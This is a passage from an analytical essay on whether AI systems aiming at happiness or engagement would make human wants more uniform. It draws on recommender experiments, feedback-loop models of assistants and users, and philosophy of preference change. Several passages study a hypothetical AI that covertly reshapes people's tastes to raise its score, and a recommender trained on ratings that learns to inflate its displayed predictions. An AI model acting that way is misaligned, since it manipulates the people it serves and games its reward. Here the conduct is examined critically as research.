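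An AI planning two years ahead gains 8 points for each person it moves to an easy taste, minus the points lost in the move. It moves the neighbour at 3 to 2 and the neighbour at 7 to 8, because each move loses only 3 points. It leaves the neighbour at 5 alone, because that move would lose 9. If it plans three years ahead, it gains 12 points per move, so it moves that neighbour too. The street might then split into the two camps from the earlier example, at 2, 2, 2, 8 and 8.

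However far ahead it planned, this AI would not merge the two groups, because moving someone from 2 to 8 loses 18 points and gains nothing. But this depends on the two tastes being equally easy to satisfy. If listeners at 8 came to score 11 a year, moving each quiet listener there would make up the 18 lost points after 18 years. An AI that plans only a short way ahead might therefore sort people into groups that one planning further ahead would eventually merge.

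Today's recommender systems are mostly of the short-sighted kind, and one large experiment found that personalised recommendations made users' listening less alike. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a randomised trial with 852,937 paying Spotify users in seventeen countries, none of whom had streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify before. For two weeks in the spring of 2019, all of them saw a shelf of ten recommended podcasts. A neural network picked the treatment group's ten using each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The only aim in both groups was to get people to listen to more podcasts.

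Personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, each person's listening was 11.5% less varied across Spotify's thirteen podcast categories, but listeners differed more from one another. Their mixes of categories were 6% further from the average mix in the treatment group (0.753 compared with 0.710).

It is less clear that the recommendations changed what anyone wanted. They could have affected people's listening just by showing them different podcasts. Listening in the rest of the app, where users searched for podcasts themselves or went to their own libraries, is better evidence of what they wanted. There the treatment group streamed 10.5% more podcasts, and each listener's choices were 3.3% less varied. But the difference between listeners rose only from 0.769 to 0.772, which was not statistically significant. The extra streaming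 also came mainly from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Some of the greater spread between listeners may therefore reflect who started listening rather than a change in anyone's tastes.

Other recommender systems have had the opposite effect. Holtz and colleagues discuss a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations left individual choices at least as varied as before but made the population's choices less varied. This can happen if four people who each like a different item, A, B, C or D, all start consuming A and B. Each person's choices are now broader but the same as everyone else's. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two experiments' results differ because they used different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The comparison also matters, because the alternative to personalisation in the Spotify experiment was a list of popular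 podcasts, which already pushed similar people towards the same things.

### A trained AI may not pursue its score

The arguments so far, for both sameness and variety, assume that the AI pursues the total its designers set. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that systems trained by reinforcement learning generally will not. In this kind of training, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Turner claims that reward shapes the system's behaviour in this way without becoming its goal.

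Suppose developers press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to that, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot may form an accurate model of how the button works. That alone gives it no motive to seize the button, because its training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes without making that most people's goal.

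If Turner is right, training an AI on people's happiness scores need not produce one that aims to raise total happiness. It might produce one that answers questions well, remembers birthdays and helps people with whatever they ask for. Such an AI would serve people's different wants without calculating whether other wants would be easier to satisfy. But training could also produce an AI that habitually recommends the same few hobbies to everyone. Turner's argument weakens the prediction that a happiness target would make people want the same things, but it doesn't show that the AI would protect variety.

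Turner acknowledges that his argument concerns methods that directly adjust a system's tendencies to act, and that it may not apply to a system that searches through possible plans for the one with the highest predicted score. The AI in the Bob example is such a system. Turner has also conceded that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen computations aimed at reward. He now thinks this is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

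A more general reply is that an AI can influence people without pursuing its score. Training will strengthen ways of talking that change what people want if those ways of talking happen to earn higher scores. This follows from Turner's own account, in which reward strengthens whatever led to it.

Ratings are a plausible example. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues discuss research in which people saw a system's prediction of how much they would like an item. After trying the item, people rated it higher if researchers had artificially raised the prediction and lower if researchers had lowered it. If developers rewarded a system for high ratings and let it choose the predictions it displayed, training would tend to favour inflated predictions, even if nothing in the system represented ratings as a goal. However, the experiments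 measured what people reported, and people can report more enjoyment without wanting anything different.

Turner answers that selecting for high scores also selects for everything that goes along with them. If the conversations that made people happiest in training were also the ones that gave them what they asked for, training would strengthen helpfulness just as much as influence. Which of the two an AI learns depends on what it tries during training and how soon the results affect its score. In Bob's case, leaving him alone scores higher over two steps, but converting him scores higher over ten. Short training conversations would therefore strengthen the habit of leaving him alone, while longer ones could strengthen the habit of converting him if the AI sometimes tried it.

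This matters for changes that take a generation, because no training run lasts that long. Training therefore can't directly reward an AI for a shift in wants that only raises happiness decades later. Slow convergence would have to come from an AI that plans far ahead, or from small changes that each raise happiness quickly. In the street example, every year's move did so when persuasion itself didn't reduce total happiness.

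### When sameness pays and when variety does

Many goods are partly shared and partly scarce. Suppose twelve people each spend Saturday in their favourite park. Each visitor scores 20, minus 1 for every other visitor there, and each open park takes 20 points off the total. If the AI can choose everyone's favourite, one park gives a total of 88, two give 140, three give 144 and four give 136. The AI does best by creating three groups of four people, each with a different favourite park.

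In a larger population the best group size would still be four or five, so the number of favourite parks would grow with the population. The AI would do best with a separate favourite for each person if opening a park cost nothing, and with one park for everyone if visitors didn't mind company.

The AI therefore gains from making people want the same things when outcomes are shared, when each option takes a lot of resources to set up, or when it can't tell people apart. It gains from making their wants more varied when they compete for things that no one can copy or share, as long as this takes less effort than making them indifferent or getting them to want something plentiful. If it can serve each person separately with the same resources, it has no reason to change people's wants in either direction.

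## The case that feedback between people and AI causes convergence without any such aim

An assistant that tries only to learn what its user wants can still change those wants, because the user also learns from the assistant. Some researchers think this loop could reduce the differences between people even if nobody set an AI to maximise happiness. If they are right, the choice of objective matters less than who learns from whom, and replacing the happiness target with a safer one would not be enough to preserve those differences.

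### An assistant that remembers its user's past

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of the feedback loop, which includes the running average described earlier. Each simulated person has values V and an assistant with an estimate M of those values. Each person also has an optimum E, the set of values that would bring the highest utility in current conditions. For example, as a population ages, E might move towards a stronger sense of duty to elderly relatives.

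At every step, the assistant updates its estimate:

new M = (1 − λ)·M + λ·V

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate. The person's values change as well:

change in V = α·(M − V) + w_soc·(P − V) + w_learn·(E − V) + a small random change

P is the average of the person's closest contacts. The weights α, w_soc and w_learn set how strongly the assistant, the contacts and experience of current conditions, respectively, influence the person.

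Suppose a person is at 0.5 on one scale, the assistant's estimate is 0.4, the person's contacts average 0.3, and the optimum is 0.8. In the default settings, α and λ are 0.1 and the other two weights are 0.05. The assistant and the contacts each pull the person down by 0.01, while experience pulls the person up by 0.015. Ignoring the random change, the person moves to 0.495, further from the optimum. The assistant raises its estimate to 0.41.

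Now suppose the optimum moves steadily by a distance v at each step, and leave out the contacts. The person and the assistant end up following it at the same speed, some distance behind. To keep up that speed, the assistant's estimate has to trail the person by v/λ, so the assistant pulls the person back by αv/λ at every step. Experience has to make up for this pull and also move the person forward by v. This gives

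lag = (α + λ)/(λ·w_learn) × v

With the default settings, the person lags behind the optimum by the distance it moves in 40 steps. Without the assistant's influence (α = 0), the lag would be 20 steps. If the assistant learned five times as fast, the lag would be 24 steps.

People in the model use their assistant less when it stops matching them, but this protects them little. The gap between person and assistant is always v/λ, however strong the assistant's influence, α. A more influential assistant therefore holds its user further back without seeming any more out of date. Partly for this reason, the researchers favour assistants whose influence weakens when conditions change.

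The lag does not make people more alike. If everyone's optimum moves in the same direction at the same speed, everyone falls behind by the same amount, so the gaps between people stay the same.

### Contacts who meet in the middle

In this model, people converge because they influence each other. Tomašev and colleagues prove a theorem about a population whose members have different but fixed optima. If contacts have very little influence compared with experience, everyone settles at their own optimum. As the influence of contacts grows without limit, everyone settles at the average of all the optima.

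The simplest case has two people who influence each other, with optima at +1 and −1. By symmetry, they settle at some x and −x. Experience pulls the first person up with a force of w_learn·(1 − x), and the other person, who is 2x away, pulls them down with a force of w_soc·2x. If the two weights are equal, the forces balance when 1 − x = 2x, which puts the two people at +1/3 and −1/3. If the social weight were five times the learning weight, they would settle at about +0.09 and −0.09.

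The assistants' weight α does not appear in this result because each assistant's estimate catches up with its user once the two people stop moving. M − V is then zero, so the assistant exerts no pull. The assistants affect only how long the process takes. The table gives the first person's position, calculated from the model's continuous-time equations with its default weights. Both people start at their own optimum, with accurate assistants, and then begin to influence each other.

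| Step | Without assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

An assistant that learns only from its own user protects variety for a while, because it keeps reinforcing values that the user's contacts are weakening. Two people without AI would converge on the same values sooner. AI could still speed up convergence indirectly by putting more people in contact, since densely connected networks lose their local differences faster.

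Convergence also requires people to listen to those who differ from them. One extension of the model borrows the older idea that people listen only to those who already think much as they do. If the two people ignored anyone whose views were more than 1.5 away from their own, they would stay at +1 and −1.

### Values that every assistant shares

Real assistants do not learn only from their own users. Developers also train them on common principles, such as the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In an appendix, Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of developer's values, C, which attracts every assistant's estimate with a strength of w_const. Each assistant then settles between its user and C:

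M = (λ·V + w_const·C)/(λ + w_const)

The estimate never fully catches up with the user, so the assistant's pull no longer disappears. It draws the user towards C with strength α·w_const/(λ + w_const).

If α, λ and w_const are all 0.1, this strength is 0.05, the same as the learning weight. If C is 0 and the two people never meet, they settle at +1/2 and −1/2. If they instead influence each other with a weight of 0.05, they settle at +1/4 and −1/4.

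People would converge even if the developer's values weren't a compromise between theirs. If C were +1, the two isolated people would settle at 1 and 0, which is still one unit apart instead of two. Changing C moves the point people converge towards but doesn't affect how close together they get, which depends on the strength of the pull.

A happiness target would work like C only if the AI found that one want was the easiest to satisfy and steered everyone towards it.

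Assistants that learn from each other could also create a common pull without any help from developers. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two users who never meet but whose assistants train on each other's output. When the assistants learned much faster from each other than from their users, they became more like each other than like their users. Slower exchange would also have an effect. If each assistant adjusted to the other and to its user at the same rate of 0.1, the equations imply that the two users would settle at about +0.43 and −0.43.

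### Outputs that become training data

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* models a loop that runs through successive generations of one AI. Each person has a taste in how to do some task, such as how long to make an abstract, and the AI begins with an accurate picture of how tastes vary. Since explaining a taste takes effort, people choose the amount of explanation that minimises

(output − taste)² + cost of explaining

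People with common tastes accept the AI's default. People with less common tastes explain what they want, and those with the rarest tastes do the task themselves if that takes less effort than explaining. The mismatch is largest for people who only just accept the default, because it suits them badly but not quite badly enough to make explaining worthwhile.

The next AI then trains on these outputs, which vary less than people's tastes do, and this makes the AI harder to steer. Suppose the average taste is 0 and someone who wants 2 conveys this with random error of variance 1. An AI that expects tastes to have a variance of 1 gives equal weight to the request and the average, so its output averages 1. If it expected a variance of 0.25, it would give the request a weight of one fifth, and its output would average 0.4. The person would have to explain more or accept a worse match, and many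 would accept the worse match. The following AI would learn from even more uniform outputs.

If everyone has to use the AI, the result depends on the people with the rarest tastes. The researchers prove that when tastes are spread symmetrically within fixed limits, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. This happens because the benefit of explaining one's taste is at most the squared distance between that taste and the average, while the explanation needed to move the output keeps growing. If tastes have no limit but their variance is finite, someone is always far enough from the default to keep explaining, so the outputs never become identical in a finite number of rounds. Their variance may still shrink towards zero. The researchers believe it does for bell-shaped populations but have not proved it.

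Three things can weaken the spiral. One is making it easier for people to explain what they want, for example through better interfaces or saved instructions. If this happens fast enough, outputs can regain all their original variety. But if it happens too slowly and tastes have fixed limits, outputs can become identical first. By then the AI predicts that everybody wants the same thing, and their requests no longer change what it produces.

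People can also refuse to use the AI, which keeps the variance of outputs above a positive minimum. In the simulations, this option produced cycles. As the AI became more uniform, people with rare tastes went back to working without it. Their work restored variety to the training data, which made the AI useful to them again, so they returned.

Finally, developers can add human work to the training data, but the effect depends heavily on whose work they add. The researchers simulated a population whose tastes had a variance of 1. Adding data from the 1% of people with the most extreme tastes kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, compared with only 0.05 when the data came from the 50% closest to the average.

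People's tastes stay fixed throughout this spiral. For their wants to converge, people would also have to come to like what the AI gives them. The researchers suggest that this could make the problem worse, but they do not model it. If it happened, the AI's default would affect people much as the developer's values C do.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

People might adopt an AI's output more readily if they took it for expert knowledge. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and n people, all estimating the same unknown quantity. At each step, everyone takes a measurement with some random error. The people tell the AI their current beliefs, and the AI sends back a summary. The people treat this summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident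 beliefs.

Suppose the AI gives weight a to each person's stated belief, and each of n people gives weight b to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means taking the stated certainty at face value. Each time old evidence travels to the AI and back, its total weight is multiplied by n·a·b. If this product is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, they are certain to settle on something false. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so errors in the earliest measurements grow fourfold with each round trip, while new measurements add only a fixed amount. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so old evidence falls to a quarter of its weight with each round trip.

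For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to exceed the threshold. A very large population won't necessarily exceed it, because people may give less weight to each voice as the group grows.

This result is more about error than variety. People in the model come to agree both above and below the threshold, because they are all measuring the same thing, and the feedback loop determines whether what they agree on is true. Musical tastes, by contrast, have no single true value to find. But the result does suggest that a population could become firmly attached to an answer that depends more on early accidents than on anything people learned later.

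Giving everyone a separate AI would not necessarily prevent lock-in. With only one person in the loop, the condition for getting stuck becomes a·b > 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. Different people could then get stuck on different beliefs, which would be lock-in without homogenisation.

Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people with views on questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. In each round, the same model acted as an "authority" that read all 100 views and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. A larger model placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1.

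Views converged on all four questions, but they ended near 0.1 or 0.9 instead of in the middle. On a question about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the simulated people began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and finished around 0.9. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority. Although the starting views came from Reddit, one language model wrote all the summaries and revised views, so its biases may also partly explain the shared endpoint.

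Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT models over a year. They identified the concepts in each conversation, focused on the 2.5% most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were in users' messages. If the feedback loop reduces variety, that variety should fall over time, and faster after each switch to a GPT version trained on newer human data.

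Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three version switches the researchers could study, although at one switch only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to lower variety after new versions arrived, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence, because something else might have changed on the same dates. The data also record what people wrote about, and someone can raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot without wanting anything different.

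### Loops that drive people apart

Feedback does not always lead to agreement. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a recommender built only to predict what a user will like. It scores each item based on its estimate of the user's tastes, shows high-scoring items more often and adjusts the estimate to fit the user's reactions. The researchers assume that a user comes to like items with positive scores slightly more and items with negative scores slightly less.

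They prove that, as long as the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, where the system's estimate shows no leaning. From any other starting point, the estimated leanings grow stronger overall in every round. With a single kind of content, such as cooking videos, a user at 0.1 would move up and a user at −0.1 would move down, so the system would push them apart just by predicting each of them well. But if everyone began slightly above zero, they would all become keener on cooking videos.

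The homogenisation spiral can also split people's outputs. In the simulations, many outputs gathered at the default, but others formed new peaks on either side of it, because the AI pulled unusual requests towards the nearest cluster in its training data. A feedback loop therefore brings people together only if it draws them all towards the same point. Conversation between people with different values, a developer's principles or a single trusted authority can do this, but an accurate profile of each person does not.

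### How much the models assume

The strength of AI's influence, α, is an input to these models. Tomašev and colleagues set it at 0.1 by default, and much of the effect depends on that choice. If α were 0.01, the two isolated people whom the developer's values brought to +1/2 and −1/2 would instead end up at about +0.91 and −0.91. Experiments show that AI systems can persuade people, but we cannot learn from the models how much an assistant changes its user's values over years of ordinary use.

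Tomašev and colleagues also give everyone an assistant with the same settings. Nobody in their simulations is born or dies, which they say is reasonable only for periods shorter than a generation. A population's wants could easily take longer than that to change, and each new generation might bring fresh differences or learn its values from the same few assistants.

Their most important assumption is that conditions favour a particular set of values for each person. In the model, someone's own utility depends on how close they are to their optimum:

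utility = exp(−2 × distance²)

A person at their optimum scores 1. The two people who settled at +1/3 and −1/3 are each 2/3 away from their optimum, so each scores about 0.41. If they met at 0, each would score about 0.14. Convergence makes them less happy, so an AI set to maximise their total happiness would try to weaken their influence on each other, which is the opposite of what the AI did on the street where everyone heard the same music.

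But the optimum may not be worth following. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, for example by rewarding people who care less about human rights. An assistant that held its users back from adapting would then protect them. And if no set of values is best for each person, the model gives no reason to think the two people are worse off at +1/3 and −1/3 than at +1 and −1.

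## Whether a satisfied population with uniform wants would be worse off

Suppose the AI on the street with shared music has finished its work. The three neighbours all want the volume at 4 and hear it at 4, so each scores 20. The AI set the volume in the first year and never changed it again, so the street's total rose from 28 to 60 entirely because the AI changed what the neighbours want. Anyone who thinks they are now worse off has to explain what they have lost. Philosophers argued about similar cases long before anyone applied them to AI, mostly in debates about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being.

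### The case that nothing is lost

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If the scores measure pleasure, the neighbours' lives have improved. To a hedonist, it doesn't matter where the pleasure came from or whether the people next door enjoy the same things. Hedonists can accept that sameness might later cause problems such as boredom, but a total of pleasure over time would already reflect them.

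Other philosophers think that well-being consists in getting what you want, whether or not it feels good. They may be no more likely to object to the AI, because a preference is satisfied when it matches the world, and someone can produce the match by changing either one. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke argues that utilitarians who value satisfied preferences should sometimes change the preferences. In one of her cases, Ann is a teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents should try to interest her in painting, sport or perhaps punk. Later Ann is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains and he wants to go to the sea, but they want to go together and can afford only one trip. Zinke thinks that a friend who wanted to satisfy them both should try to change what at least one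 of them prefers. The neighbours had the same problem, with three people instead of two.

In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) defines the "proactive" view as the view that a person benefits directly from acquiring a new desire that is then satisfied. On the opposing "reactive" view, only the satisfaction of existing desires can benefit someone. The proactive view fits cases such as introducing a friend to a dish they come to love, which seems to do them good even though they had no desire for it before. It also helps to explain why death is bad for a newborn baby, who has no desires about the years ahead. If the proactive view is correct, the neighbours' new liking for volume 4 counts as much as their old tastes did.

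Agreement can also be moral progress. Zinke mentions a character, Cen, who wants to torture a cat. If everyone like Cen lost that desire, people's wants would become more alike, and few of us would regret the change. The same is true of the desire to own slaves. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian who defended individuality, wrote in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859) that we could almost measure human well-being by the number and importance of the truths that people no longer dispute.

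This is a good reply to the claim that every loss of variety is bad, but it offers less support for what the AI did. A happiness maximiser chooses the shared want by how easily it can be satisfied. If enslaved people had come to enjoy slavery, they and their owners would have wanted the same thing, and total happiness might have risen too. Agreement is progress only if the shared want is better than the wants it replaces, and being easy to satisfy doesn't make a want more likely to be better.

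### Making people want what they already have

Zinke then takes her own view to an extreme. She imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will passionately want it to be even. Once everybody is connected, they all want the same thing, the world as it is, and total satisfaction is as high as it can be for that population. A utilitarian who doesn't mind how preferences come to be satisfied has a duty to connect everyone. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, but says the rest of her paper will not interest readers who are happy with it.

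People might object that they want to keep their current preferences. Zinke replies that the machine can get around this by changing preferences in the right order. If Ann wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to interfere with that ambition, the machine removes her wish for non-interference before it changes the ambition, so it never acts against a wish she still has. The only exception is a wish that also applies to itself, such as the wish that nobody interfere with this very wish. Even then, the machine might satisfy enough other preferences to outweigh the frustration of that one.

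Zinke considers a rule that would prohibit the machine. It requires satisfying people's existing preferences and permits changing them only when they can't be satisfied, for example because they are wildly unrealistic or conflict with one another. The rule would still permit a change of mind about the honeymoon. It would also seem to permit what the AI did on the street, since one set of speakers can't satisfy three people with different ideal volumes. So even a rule designed to protect existing wants allows homogenisation where people have to share an outcome. Zinke also doubts that preference utilitarians can justify the rule in their own terms, since its appeal seems to come from the value of shaping your own preferences, and they recognise no value except satisfaction.

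Brian Barry, a political philosopher, defended a more restrictive view in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989). He was answering John Rawls, who had objected that people who cared only about satisfaction would have to be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" if these promised more of it. As Dietz explains, Barry thought Rawls had misunderstood why satisfaction matters. In Barry's view, it is good for me to have my actual wants satisfied, not to have as many satisfied wants as possible. Barry mentions a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil puts him into the body and career of a rock star, while someone else takes over his house and his life with his wife. The songwriter complains that this isn't what he bargained for, and Barry agrees, because the man wanted to keep his own life and have hit songs in it.

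On Barry's view, the neighbours' 32 extra points are not a benefit, because the neighbour who wanted silence never got it. Goodin (1991), in *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, replies that wants have no moral claims of their own, because they belong to people. He argues that utilitarians should care about how people's lives go, including whether they fulfil their projects. This would make the neighbours' case less serious than Ann's, since few people's projects depend on the volume of evening music.

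The best-known example for Barry's position comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have plenty of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You would have a very strong desire satisfied every day for the rest of your life, yet Parfit finds it implausible that this would make your life better. Christoph Fehige has a gentler version, which Dietz also discusses. Someone paints a tree beside Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. Fehige asks whether this does Kate any good.

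However, these reactions are hard to turn into a theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. Dietz points out that even if the hypnosis did her no good, giving her the book now would. A friend who knew about the hypnosis in advance could also do her good by ordering the book before she wanted it. New desires therefore seem to count once they exist or are certain to exist, which makes it hard to explain why creating a desire and then satisfying it adds nothing. Fehige's solution is that leaving a desire unsatisfied is bad, but satisfying it is no better than never having had it. This explains all the cases, but it implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born.

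Barry's position also offers little protection against changes that take generations. Babies have no taste in music, so an AI that raised every child on the street to like volume 4 would not override any taste the children already had. Their parents might object, but that would be a complaint about the parents' own wants. Barry therefore has a strong objection to an AI that changes adults' tastes, but a much weaker one to an AI that leaves adults alone and shapes the tastes of later generations.

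### Wants with the wrong history

A critic of the patient AI needs to object to how people acquire their wants. The social theorist Jon Elster raised such an objection against every variety of utilitarianism in *Sour Grapes: Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982). He asks why a society should base its choices on what people want if the process that shapes their wants has already settled the choice.

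Elster's example, which he also uses in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such a preference adaptive, meaning that it has adjusted to the available options. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, this adjustment is an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

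Elster also objects that if people's wants adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, and we could no longer use utilitarianism to decide what to do. The street example comes close to this. The total is 60 whichever volume the neighbours come to share, so their satisfaction gives the AI no reason to choose one volume over another.

Barry doubted that adaptation is a defect. Reviewing Elster's book for the London Review of Books, he wrote that most of us tend to acquire a taste for what we can get and lose our taste for what we can't. Elster objected that this happens without our noticing, but every desire has causes. Barry asked why we should consider such changes irrational instead of "non-rational but fortunate". If the fox is irrational, it is because he deceives himself about the grapes. Someone in 1850 who liked knick-knacks more and poaching less than people did in 1750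 need not have deceived himself about anything.

The neighbours pass Barry's test as long as the AI didn't lie to them. This is compatible with his later article, because a change of taste can be reasonable without being a benefit that an AI should get credit for.

Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many of the adaptive preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes good ones from bad ones by the person's own appraisal. Suppose an injury ends someone's football career and they come to love chess. If they think about it and are glad to care about chess, the preference seems to be a good one. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner also rejects Ben Colburn's claim that preferences formed by covert influences are defective. If he is right, the neighbours' new preferences are not defective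 just because the AI shaped them secretly, although the secrecy might be wrong for other reasons.

But a person's appraisal is a useful check only if whatever changed the preference did not also change the appraisal. An injury can change which games people play without changing their view of which preferences are worth having. Zinke's machine changes both, and so could an AI that talked with someone every day for years. The former footballer's gladness is therefore better evidence than the neighbours' gladness would be.

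Defenders of the AI can also point out that nobody chooses their first wants. The neighbour who loved silence may have grown up in a quiet house. Parents, schools, churches and advertisers shape what people want, and nineteenth-century French and Italian governments did so on purpose. If those influences don't invalidate a want, it isn't obvious why an AI's influence should.

Upbringing also shapes what people want, so outside influence as such is not a good objection. A more precise objection is that a single AI has chosen everyone's wants by how much they add to its own score. Most children are influenced by people and institutions that disagree with one another, and few of these encourage wants because they are easy to satisfy. But a village with one church, one school and one employer might leave its children less room to develop different wants than the AI would, and anyone who condemns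 the AI on these grounds should be willing to criticise the village too.

### Reality, character and cost

If something besides satisfaction matters in a life, the neighbours could be worse off however they came by their wants. The standard argument that something else matters is Robert Nozick's experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He thinks we would have reason to refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experience of doing and being so.

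If Nozick is right, hedonism is false, and the simplest defence of the AI fails. A hedonist can reply that people refuse the machine out of fear or attachment to the lives they have, and that neither is evidence of how good life in the tank would be. Even if that reply fails, the example does not directly show that the people on the uniform street are worse off. Nozick objects to losing contact with reality, and these neighbours hear real music and know each other. People can also lose contact with reality without losing variety, since a thousand people in tanks could each have a different programme.

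Nozick also mentions a transformation machine, which would turn us into whatever kind of person we would like to be. This is closer to the AI on the street, except that the AI decides what kind of person each neighbour will be.

Mill objects to sameness itself in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, but some of his reasons are weaker against an AI than against Victorian public opinion. He argues, for instance, that people differ in what gives them pleasure and pain, so they can't all thrive in the same moral climate, just as plants can't all thrive in the same physical climate. An AI that changes what gives people pleasure removes this difficulty, because it makes them suited to the same moral climate.

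Another of Mill's reasons still applies. He thinks that people develop judgement, discrimination and self-control by making choices, and that someone who lets the world choose their plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. The neighbours did not choose volume 4 in any way that exercised these abilities. If developing them is part of living well, as Mill believed, an AI that did the same with people's careers, friendships and politics would make them much worse off. But this is an objection to passivity rather than uniformity. It would apply just as much if the AI had quietly steered each neighbour to a different taste, and it wouldn't apply to people who thought hard and all reached the same conclusion.

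Mill also warns that people who have not seen diversity for some time soon become unable to conceive of it. If so, a population with uniform wants would be a poor judge of whether it was missing anything.

In his 1981 essay on equality of welfare, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin describes Louis, who sets out to acquire expensive tastes, such as plovers' eggs and old claret. A government that wanted everyone to have equal welfare would have to give Louis extra money to keep him as satisfied as his neighbours, and Dworkin thinks this would be unfair. He prefers to give people fair shares of resources and let them decide which tastes are worth the expense.

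In the earlier example, the sailor, the opera-goer and the walker shared 12 units of resources, and the AI gained by turning the other two into walkers because walking takes fewer resources. If each of them instead had 4 units to spend as they liked, the opera-goer could still go to the opera, though less often than the walker went walking, without using anyone else's share. Dworkin also notes that someone like Louis may expect less satisfaction from the new taste and want it anyway, because he thinks a life that includes it is better. An AI that aims only at total satisfaction has to treat that choice as a mistake.

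Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, uses an idea of Dworkin's to describe someone who ranks her possible preferences only by how easily she could satisfy them. Such a person could not really be committed to anything. A loving partner wants the relationship to go well, but also wants to go on loving and takes steps to ensure it. Someone committed to ending world poverty would not take a pill that replaced that commitment with an interest in stamps, even if the new interest were easier to satisfy. A happiness maximiser chooses everyone's wants the way Voorhoeve's uncommitted person would choose her own. The people it changes could still be devoted to what they end up wanting, but they would lose the commitments they had before.

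### Whether later approval settles it

The AI could defend itself by pointing out that everyone now says they are glad of the change. Their approval is informative, because people can have their desires satisfied and still regret having them. Parfit supposes that the person addicted to the harmless drug will always regret the addiction, even though the desire for the drug is satisfied every morning. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of his cases, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, which he would favour beforehand but oppose afterwards, because he would dislike the life.

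Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), considers a person who will prefer to be single if they marry and to be married if they stay single, and so will be dissatisfied either way. A capable happiness maximiser creates the reverse situation, in which people approve of whatever it does. The neighbours would approve of silence if it moved them to silence, and of volume 8 if it moved them to that. If it left them alone, they would probably stand by the tastes they started with. Since they would approve of any of these options, their approval isn't a reason to choose one over another.

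Bykvist's view is more favourable to the AI. He argues that when you choose whether to lead a life, it doesn't matter how you would have felt about that life if you had never led it. The neighbour who wanted silence would have disliked the prospect of enjoying music every night, but on this view that dislike shouldn't count against a life in which the neighbour no longer feels it.

Policy makers have a version of the same problem. Cass Sunstein has long argued that nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter their options, should make people better off as judged by themselves. L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which can change what people care about in ways they could not have foreseen. In "As Judged By Themselves" (2019), Paul and Sunstein argue that the standard becomes ambiguous when an intervention changes the person doing the judging.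 They may judge it differently before and after, and the standard doesn't settle which judgement to use.

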